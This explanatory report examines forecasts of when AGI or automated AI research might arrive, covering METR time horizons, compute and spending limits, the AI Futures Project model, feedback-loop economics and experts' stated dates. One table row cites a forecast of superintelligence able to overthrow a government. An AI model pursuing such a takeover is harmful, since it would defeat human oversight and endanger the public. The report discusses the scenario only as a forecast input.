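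The growth may also be fastest where it is easiest to measure. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Companies train models in these fields with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and makes a model more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to them. Good choices of research direction are much harder to reward, because it may take months to find out whether they were good.

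METR has tried another measure that deals with some of these problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. METR used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, while six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Above those budgets, people would achieve more for the same money. The best models still produced real gains of 1% to 1.5% on a program that people had already improved 78 times.

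Time horizons are good evidence that AI systems are improving quickly at well-defined computer work, but weaker evidence about when they could take over a job. Several models of automated AI research nevertheless use them as an input.

### What drives the growth

METR fits an exponential to task length because it describes past data better than a straight line does, and because the data show no sign of slowing. But METR acknowledges that if the curve is going to level off, small differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of its final level. An exponential trend continues only while something drives it, so the inputs are a better guide to when growth will end.

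80,000 Hours argued in detail in 2025 that those inputs could keep growing until 2028 and perhaps until 2032. Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, had been growing more than fourfold a year. Researchers had also been finding methods that cut the compute needed for the same result to about a tenth every two years, roughly a threefold gain each year. Together, these trends increased "effective compute", the amount that the old methods would have needed, about twelvefold a year. Over five years, that is an increase of about 250,000 times, close to what 80,000 Hours estimates between GPT-2 and GPT-4. If the trend continued, the best models of 2028 would be about as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2.

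Companies can also use the compute to do more reinforcement learning, to let a model think longer about each problem, or to give it memory and tools so that it can carry out a long series of steps. A modest improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so about 82% of the time.

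### Money, chips, power and people

All of this requires larger and larger inputs, and 80,000 Hours expected the limits to appear around 2028 to 2032:

- Money. In 2025 it put the cost of a training run of the size expected by 2028 at about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. The next tenfold increase would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and the one after that would need trillions.
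- Chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all the leading AI chips, was still using most of its most advanced capacity for phones. It could make five times as many AI chips by shifting production, but fifty times as many would need a huge number of new factories.
- Power. At the rate of chip sales in 2025, AI chips would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028. Ten times as many would use 40%.
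- People. New ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, and no company can repeat that many times.

Investment has grown faster than it needed to for this argument to hold. Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies' planned investment is 77% above the previous year's $410 billion. Most of the increase is for AI data centres. Anthropic's revenue has grown too. 80,000 Hours put it at about $1 billion for 2024, and in August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that it had reached a rate of more than $65 billion a year. Growth like this gives investors a reason to fund the next round.

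But fast growth in spending also means reaching its limit sooner. If the four companies' investment kept growing by 77% a year, it would pass $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of the current US economy. Nobody would lend or spend that much unless AI was already producing enormous income, and AI that did so might well count as AGI under some definitions. Without that income, spending will have to grow more slowly before 2032.

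Power leads to a similar conclusion. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of AI data centres lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site's capacity doubled every year, it would need 30 gigawatts by 2031, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. Companies can spread the load over several sites and buy more efficient chips, but they cannot build power stations and transmission lines as quickly as they can order chips.

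### Could the slowdown start in 2027?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essay series on AI and compute. He expects this because much of the recent progress came from scaling up reinforcement learning and letting models think for longer, and he considers both expensive ways to make further gains.

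Scaling up reinforcement learning could give a temporary boost, because the early increases need little extra compute while the later ones depend on new data centres. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the compute for training a model, making it ten times larger raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase raises the total to 5.5 times what it was. In 2025, 80,000 Hours estimated that companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning about a thousandfold from the level of DeepSeek's R1, an early reasoning model. At ten times a year, that growth would last three years, until about 2028.

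Longer thinking raises the cost of every use of a model, whereas a company pays for training only once. A system that can complete a month-long project, but only with an enormous amount of computation, could still be too expensive to replace a worker.

METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic is the best recent evidence against an early slowdown. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found the company's benchmark scores had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It saw no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop progress in the next twelve months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the investigation.

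Outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cover most of the key evidence. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress depends more on money than METR thinks and will slow when spending does.

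Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI research has sped up and now expects it to be fully automated sooner, but he still thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back progress later. Twelve months without a bottleneck would take the trend only to late 2027, about when Ord expects the slowdown to become visible. So METR and Ord disagree less than they seem to, and 2028 will be a much better test of both views.

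### What happens to the odds if AGI has not come by 2032?

80,000 Hours concludes that the years to about 2032 are unusually important because either AI will become good enough in that time to pay for its own growth and help with AI research, or progress will slow. It considers the two outcomes about equally likely, though the author's estimate for the first varied between 30% and 80% from day to day.

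In the past, each tenfold increase in compute has brought a roughly similar step forward in ability, so the speed of progress depends on how quickly compute multiplies. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each went from tripling every year to growing by 50% a year, every step would take 2.7 times as long. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took 2.5 years, would take nearly seven. 80,000 Hours says it would take more than 14, which is too long on these assumptions. With fewer steps each year, there would be fewer chances for one of them to lead to AGI.

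An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a forecast. Two forecasters give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2031, if it has not already arrived. The first keeps the chance at 10% for every later year. The second lowers it to 3% from 2032 because they expect growth in compute to have slowed by then.

| | Steady 10% a year | 10%, then 3% from 2032 |
|---|---|---|
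| Chance before 2032 | 41% | 41% |
| Chance before 2042 | 79% | 56% |
| Median date in 2027 | 2033 | 2037 |
| Median date in 2032, if AGI has not arrived | 2038 | 2054 |

The two forecasters give the same probabilities for every year before 2032, although their medians are four years apart. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2032, the second forecaster should push their median back by 17 years, even if nothing surprising has happened.

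There are good reasons to think the fall will be gentler than from 10% to 3%. The data centres will still exist in 2032, and AI research will have far more people and compute than in 2026, even if neither is growing as fast. If AGI depends on a new idea, the number of researchers and experiments may matter more than how fast those numbers grow. If companies deliberately delayed large training runs for safety reasons, they could also still do them later. Rapid growth might then extend into the mid-2030s, which would make 2032 a much less important date.

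## How do models of automated AI research produce a date?

Unlike a plain trend, models of automated AI research account for the fact that AI systems can speed up the work that produces better AI systems. The best-known of these models comes from the AI Futures Project. Two of its builders gave median dates for AGI in April 2026, based partly on the model. Daniel Kokotajlo's was about mid-2029, and Eli Lifland's was about mid-2033. They disagree mainly about a few quantities that nobody can measure well yet.

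### Dates from computing power

The earliest models of this family contain no feedback loop. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when transformative AI would arrive, defining it as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Her method, biological anchors, uses the human brain to estimate how much computation training such a system would take. One anchor is the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, about 10^24 operations. Another is all the computation nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^41. Cotra spread her probability over these and several anchors in between. She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year as chips got cheaper, budgets grew and algorithms improved. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the total probability she assigned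 to requirements a developer could meet by then. The AI Futures Project gives her median as 2050.

The anchors are the weakest part of the method. Nobody knows whether training an AI system should take as much computation as a human brain performs during childhood or as much as evolution required, and the two figures differ by seventeen powers of ten. Even if effective compute kept growing twelvefold a year, the rate 80,000 Hours estimated, it would take almost sixteen years to cross that range.

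Epoch AI's direct approach, from 2023, estimates the compute required from scaling laws instead of the brain. These laws describe how a language model's predictions improve as its training compute grows. In the approach, a judge reads a passage word by word and has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote it. If each word multiplies the odds of the right answer by 1.01 on average, the odds reach 100 to 1 after about 460 words. With a better model, each word might multiply the odds by only 1.001, and the judge would need about 4,600 words. The scaling laws give the compute at which a model could fool the judge for a given length, such as that of a scientific paper. Epoch combined this requirement with projections of spending, chips and algorithms, and got a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2033.

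This approach assumes that a system can do a scientist's work if nobody can tell its papers from the scientist's. Epoch treated the resulting compute estimate as an upper limit, because a system might do good research without imitating people. But the estimate could also be too low, because scaling laws describe average performance across text, and the few sentences in a paper that contain the discovery hardly affect the average.

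Later models include AI's contribution to its own development. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch's GATE divide AI research into many tasks and estimate the increase in effective compute needed to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. As AI takes over tasks, research gets more labour and progress speeds up. Davidson's original settings gave AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project says newer data bring the model's date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE gives 2034. Sarma and colleagues warn that influential models of this kind still lack independent validation.

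### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project sets the compute requirement by extrapolating from what AI systems can already do. Its model has five main milestones, and the group defines AGI as the fourth.

| Milestone | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI company |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Also choose and interpret experiments as well as the company's best researcher, so that human researchers are no longer needed |
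| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, enough to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

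In the original version, the date of the automated coder depends on METR's time horizon. The forecaster chooses a time horizon long enough to replace the coders and extends the trend until it reaches that length. The model then adjusts the trend for three things. Growth in compute and staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring the date forward. Finally, each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. The group argues that the curve must eventually shoot upwards, because an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon. The model runs many simulations with different settings to get a distribution of dates.

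After the automated coder stage, the model mainly tracks research taste, which is the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. From then on, better coding helps less and less because a company has limited compute for experiments.

Each milestone therefore speeds up research by less than one might expect. In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project associated the automated coder with coding 20 to 32 times as fast as without AI, but research as a whole speeds up much less. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows why with a smaller model, in which Thomas Kwa assumes that people concentrate on the tasks AI cannot do. If AI can do a share *f* of the tasks, this multiplies the labour on the rest by 1/(1 − *f*), or by 100 when *f* is 99%. But labour is only one input. If compute and software stay the same,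 a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by between 1.6 and 5, across Kwa's range of values for the importance of labour.

The time between the automated coder and later milestones depends on how fast AI acquires research taste. With Kokotajlo's April 2026 settings, superintelligence comes one year after the automated coder. Replacing his value for the growth of research taste with Lifland's lengthens the gap to 1.75 years. Both figures are for typical settings. In individual simulations, the gap can be as short as a few months, or the feedback loop can stall until companies add more compute.

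The model's date for AGI is less reliable than its date for the automated coder. The model tracks how well AI does AI research, and the group describes its conversion of that into general ability as very rough.

### A feedback loop in numbers

A feedback loop makes progress accelerate only if it outweighs diminishing returns. As an invented example, suppose the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes 12 months, and each doubling speeds up research by 50%. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if they all require the same amount of research, and if diminishing returns make each one require 80% more than the last.

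| Doubling | No feedback or diminishing returns | Feedback only | Feedback and diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 5.3 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 3.6 | 20.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Total | 60 | 31 | 89 |

With feedback only, any number of doublings takes at most 36 months in total, so in the model the software becomes infinitely efficient within three years. In reality, a shortage of chips or data, or a physical limit, would stop it first. With diminishing returns, progress slows down even though AI still makes research 50% faster after every doubling. The two effects would cancel out if each doubling took 50% more research than the last.

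Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give the general rule. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1% rise in software efficiency increases the rate of improvement by more than 1%, with staff and compute held fixed. They call this percentage response an elasticity and divide it into two parts:

total elasticity = effect of past progress on the difficulty of research + effect of better AI on research

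In the example, the second part is 0.59. The first part is 1 without diminishing returns and 0.15 with them, so the total is 1.59 without them, above the threshold of 1, and 0.74 with them, below it. The second part is the effect of software on AI's capabilities multiplied by the effect of those capabilities on software progress, so it is small if either effect is weak.

The rule holds compute and staff fixed, but companies add both every year. Enough new compute can keep doubling times short even when the total elasticity is below 1. AGI before 2032 therefore doesn't require a self-sustaining loop, though such a loop would make it much more likely.

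The AI Futures Project's median settings of December 2025 also put the loop below the threshold. If only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take 20% longer than the last, as in the final column of the table. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster.

### How the forecasts moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median AGI forecasts over the years. The last row below applies the change of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026.

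| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 before publication, mainly because Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had persuaded him that AI with high benchmark scores would still have gaps to close before it could do the real job. Lifland's own date was later because he distrusted the team's models, which gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the automated coder. He put the superhuman coder at 2030 to allow for mistakes, then added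 a year for AGI.

In July 2025 he moved his estimate to 2033 after corrections to the model and evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools can slow programmers down. By November he had moved it to 2035 because of early results from the new AI Futures Model.

The new model's typical settings put the superhuman coder in December 2031, compared with January 2027 in the version of the old model most like it. The group attributes the difference of about five years to four changes:

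- About two years come from a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. The old model had left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software progress stayed twice as fast for ever. A bug had also exaggerated the help that AI would give along the way.
- About one year comes from slower expected growth in compute and staff.
- About one year comes from counting the compute that experiments need.
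- About one year comes from new values for other settings. Of this, 0.6 years reflects time horizons at 80% success that had grown more slowly than expected.

Only the 0.6 years clearly comes from a new measurement of AI. The dates moved later that winter mostly because of a correction to the old model, so the change is weak evidence that AI itself had slowed.

In April 2026, measurements played a larger part. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's new set of tasks showed faster growth than the old one, and models such as Claude Opus 4.6 stayed on the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to 4.5. But Kokotajlo also relied on his own judgment of how hard the job is, which no test had measured. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he lowered the time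 horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

A reader commenting on the published update by Kokotajlo and colleagues interpreted one of its charts as giving a 50% chance of AGI by July 2029. The reader asked whether this meant a 50% chance that AI could by then design and program a robot good enough to win a university competition, and the reply was yes.

In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland worked out why his date for the automated coder differed from Kokotajlo's. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave June 2028. Changing the doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved this to October 2028. Raising the required time horizon at 80% success from Kokotajlo's one year to Lifland's 125 years then moved it to December 2029, almost exactly Lifland's own result. Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, which at a steady 4.5 months each would take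 31 months. It takes only 14 in the model, which assumes that the doublings get faster, so the disagreement about what the job requires has much less effect on the date.

### The August update and its new measures

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone, because nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. It added two other ways to estimate the date. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

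The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above normal speed, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. The time left is then

*T* = *d* × log₂((*U*ₐ − 1) / (*U*₀ − 1))

where *d* is the doubling time, *U*₀ is the present uplift and *U*ₐ is the uplift at which AI could replace the coders. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months, 2 and 20, which give 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table counts from August 2026 and changes one value at a time.

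| Setting | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Required uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | April 2030 |

The present uplift is uncertain, and the estimates in the last two rows differ widely. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

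The doubling time is also doubtful. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one of the models was unusually good for its date. Employees may exaggerate, but the group points out that this would distort the growth only if they exaggerated more over time. Part of the apparent growth may also come from comparing different people and different averages, because the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from a survey.

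A reader of the update raised the more basic objection that a tool can make programmers much faster and still be useless without them. Under Kwa's formula, a company would get an uplift of 20 if AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people did the remaining 5% at their old speed. The company would still need those people unless AI could do that 5% too. The full AI Futures Model deals with this by assuming that AI eventually masters every coding task, but we can't infer when from the growth of uplift.

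All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is only modest evidence for those dates, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods, and the group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his settings for the full one.

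The update moved the medians slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, gave the automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which implies about 68% by the start of 2032. The group also clarified that its forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so the dates would be later if governments or companies were expected to slow AI down. The same assumption applies to the team's November forecast that AI could probably replace a company's researchers during 2027.

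### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best published test of the loop suggests that it exists but can't yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimate that progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Since coding agents appeared, each point has raised it by around 9%.

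The index has been rising by about 15 points a year. Compounded over 15 points, a return of 9% per point makes research 3.6 times as productive, while 15% would make it about eight times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It relies on what engineers report about their own uplift, and METR has found that people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true return could be below 9%. But the return has been increasing lately, and the paper does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

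Several things could prevent automated AI research from leading quickly to AGI. AI might lack the judgment for some parts of research, so progress would still depend on how fast people work. Companies might run short of good data or of compute for experiments. AI might also improve only at optimisation tasks with clear scores. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these narrow abilities from the broad ones that the economy needs. Narrow abilities could improve very fast while AGI remained some way off.

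Anthropic has published the most direct evidence from inside a company. It said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. By Kwa's formula, research would go about 1.35 times as fast if Claude did that 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest. Claude presumably helps with other work too, so the effect on labour could be larger. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters with late dates should revise their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic's figure is about half that threshold, if leading work counts as automating it.

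Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration, whose margin of error extends well below 2.

Ramez Naam, who is sceptical about the loop, argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026) that OpenAI's results on real research tasks had been flat. OpenAI's November figures, which show large gains since March, weaken that objection. His point about spending is harder to answer. If larger budgets explain much of the acceleration, the return of 9% may be too high. Measuring the effect of larger budgets would require companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask for these figures.

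In the same month, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined other researchers in warning of an intelligence explosion. Strictly, the term means growth like that in the "feedback only" column above, where ability would become infinite in a finite time. Such a warning can be justified even if the event is unlikely, so we can't infer from it which date the researchers consider most probable. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* reported in September on a paper by more than 20 researchers. The paper mentions tentative extrapolations that suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. That date comes from extending trends, so it adds little independent support to the models that use the same trends.

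### What pushes the date past 2032

The date depends most on whether the model assumes that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. METR reports that changing this assumption alone can move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The table shows how changing a single assumption affects three models.

| Model | Change | Usual date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's settings of December 2025 | Time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate | Automated coder in 2029 | 2034 |
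| The same | Steady growth, but doubling about every four months | Automated coder in 2029 | 2030 |
| METR's simpler model | Very strong diminishing returns | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 | 2034 |
| METR's simpler model | Very slow conversion of ability into automation | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 | About 2036 |
| Simple uplift model, Kokotajlo's settings | Uplift doubles every 15 months instead of every 5 | Automated coder in 2028 | 2032 |

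The first two rows show that steady growth delays the date past 2032 only if it is also fairly slow. If the four-month doubling time holds, an automated coder arrives before 2032 with or without the extra acceleration. In the uplift model, the date also depends on today's uplift. If that is only 1.04, a doubling time of a little over seven months would delay the automated coder until 2032.

Kwa built his model to avoid relying on time horizons or extra acceleration. It has 8 settings, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and assumes that AI never automates the last fraction of research. It still gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of research. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. That is a strong conclusion from a model that took him about 15 hours, and he says he puts little weight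 on the exact dates.

Kwa's most important setting is how much better AI must get before it can do more of the work. At the optimistic end of his range, going from half of the tasks to 99% takes about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. At the pessimistic end, it takes about a 240-million-fold increase. Kwa assumes that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If AI could do half of the tasks in January 2026 and this growth rate stayed constant, it would reach 99% in autumn 2028 in the optimistic case and mid-2033 in the pessimistic one. Measurements so far are consistent with both cases.

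Even the fivefold growth in software efficiency is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or only about 2.5-fold a year. This measure leaves out some kinds of improvement, so the true figure is probably higher, but companies don't publish it.

AI can also reach a long time horizon on some tasks without getting closer to an automated coder. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a time horizon of years or even decades at 50% success, but hours or days at 90%. If the hard part of a programmer's job is the work that nobody can easily check, a forecaster who applies the trend from easy-to-check tasks to the whole job will predict too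 early a date.

The rest of the delay is between the automated coder and AGI. In April 2026, Lifland's medians were mid-2030 for the automated coder and about mid-2033 for AGI, so he expected AI to take over coding well before 2032 but put the chance of AGI by then at slightly under half. Kokotajlo expected a gap of only about a year, largely because he thinks AI will acquire research taste faster. There was almost no direct evidence on this until P-Zero Research began testing it in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in the preliminary results at judging research ideas on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland raised his estimate in response.

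## Why do individual researchers and company leaders name such different dates?

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave 2040 as his median for full automation. Their dates differ mainly because Kokotajlo expects AI that is good at AI research to pick up its missing abilities quickly, and Erdil doubts that it will. Other people's dates often differ because they refer to different events, or because one person gives a median while another gives the earliest year worth worrying about.

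### Recent views

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed several of the people in the table below. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) features Kokotajlo and Erdil together. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with a safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board but was giving his private view. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes Patel's own forecast. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports the view of Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, and Tom's Guide reports that of Demis Hassabis, who runs it. For Sam Altman, the table uses OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

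Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his view in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Yann LeCun's view comes from Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave his in another of Patel's interviews, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

| Person | Date of view | What they expect | What would arrive |
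|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | One chance in three within a year, if nobody slows down | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government |
| Alex Turner | October 2026 | Could be 12 to 18 months away | Superintelligence |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Full automation of AI research, with superintelligence probably soon after |
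| Sam Altman | November 2026 | OpenAI's target is March 2028 | An automated AI researcher |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | AGI, which he thinks needs continual learning, better memory and reasoning, and consistency |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | By 2030 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field |
| Andrej Karpathy | – | About a decade away | AGI |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Median of 2040 | Full automation |
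| Dario Amodei | September 2026 | "Starting to happen across the industry" | AI that improves itself |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | Language models are "not a viable path" | Human-level intelligence |
| Gary Marcus | September 2026 | Not here yet | Success on at least eight of his ten tasks |

Only Erdil's date is explicitly a median. Christiano gives a one in three chance, so he thinks the year will probably pass without superintelligence. Turner says only that it could come that soon, and a company's target is a goal rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo says that AI research might become fully automated in 2027, 2028 or 2029, and that progress would then probably accelerate. This is more careful than Patel's statement that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year".

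Headlines often leave out these differences. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), published by Defense One on 19 November, reported that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Christiano's forecast fits that headline, but so would a forecast that gave it a 5% chance of arriving by then. And an expert who admits being wrong about the pace of AI doesn't necessarily think 2027 is the most likely year.

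People sometimes name an early date because the stakes are high. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, told Fortune in 2025 that the world should prepare even if Altman and Amodei were "quite optimistic" about timing. If there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, he said, people would spend some time planning for it. He is right that people should prepare, but a date chosen for planning doesn't reliably show when someone expects AGI to arrive.

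Some well-known statements include no date, so they don't indicate whether to expect AGI before or after 2032. LeCun rejects a method for building AGI, while Altman said that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI" (quoted in 80,000 Hours, 2025). Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

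### How the same people have changed their minds

FutureSearch tracks fifteen forecasts, nearly all by individuals who have published at least two precise dates under roughly similar definitions.

| Period | Moved earlier | Moved later |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2025 | Most of them, with exceptions such as Tamay Besiroglu | – |
| During 2025 | Benjamin Todd | Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community, among others |
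| January to April 2026 | Everyone who updated | Nobody |

In the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, attributed the later dates to people realising how "jagged" AI performance was, very strong at some tasks and weak at others. FutureSearch connects the three periods with the companies that were in the news: OpenAI with ChatGPT, then xAI, Meta and Google, and then Anthropic. This loosely describes the changes without explaining them, but it suggests that forecasters were reacting to the same few product releases, which would make fifteen forecasts that move together much weaker evidence than fifteen independent ones.

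The dates have kept moving earlier since April. In May, Hassabis suggested about 2030 or a little sooner, then settled on 2028 or 2029. Erdil has moved further. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Besiroglu argued that AGI would take another three decades, until about 2055. His median is now 2040, fifteen years earlier, though he may not mean quite the same thing by "AGI" and "full automation".

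FutureSearch's author half expects to know which way the next update will go, and sees that as a problem. If you give AGI a 40% chance before 2032 and are sure you will say 50% next month, you should say 50% now. A long run of changes in one direction can therefore be a sign that people react too slowly. But forecasts have moved in both directions since 2023, as most of the forecasters who changed their estimates during 2025 moved them in the opposite direction to earlier changes.

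The tracker also leaves some people out, including LeCun and Marcus. FutureSearch points out that most famous people in AI never make specific predictions, or never update them. People who think AGI is far away have less reason to keep publishing dates for it, so the fifteen forecasts are probably earlier than those of the field as a whole.

### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part

Patel had expected a debate and found that the two agreed on more than he thought they would. He identifies their main disagreement as the chance, before 2029, of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert. He gives Erdil's figure as around 20% and Kokotajlo's as over 50%. (In the conversation Erdil says 10% to 20% over the next three years, so Patel's 20% is the top of his range.)

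Erdil calls the disputed process a software-only singularity. In this scenario, the supplies of computing power and real-world data stop growing, but better AI systems find ways to get more out of the same resources. That produces still better systems, and the loop continues for many orders of magnitude before it runs out. Erdil's example is ten years of progress in six months, which would be twenty times the normal speed.

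An explosion requires AI to take over AI research and progress to accelerate enormously afterwards. With invented figures, the two views might look like this:

| | Kokotajlo's view | Erdil's view |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research before 2029 | 70% | 70% |
| If so, progress accelerates enormously in that time | 75% | 28% |
| Explosion before 2029 | 53% | 20% |

Erdil may well give the first step a lower chance too, but he says the main difference is how much each of them believes in the second step, the loop.

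This one disagreement is enough to explain the gap between their dates. Erdil gives an explosion before 2029 a probability of up to 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040. If he raised that 20% to 50% with the rest of his view unchanged, and an explosion led to full automation within a year or two, his median would move to around 2029 or 2030. The two men's probabilities for an explosion are only about 30 percentage points apart, and Patel says they both accept that this is not a huge difference.

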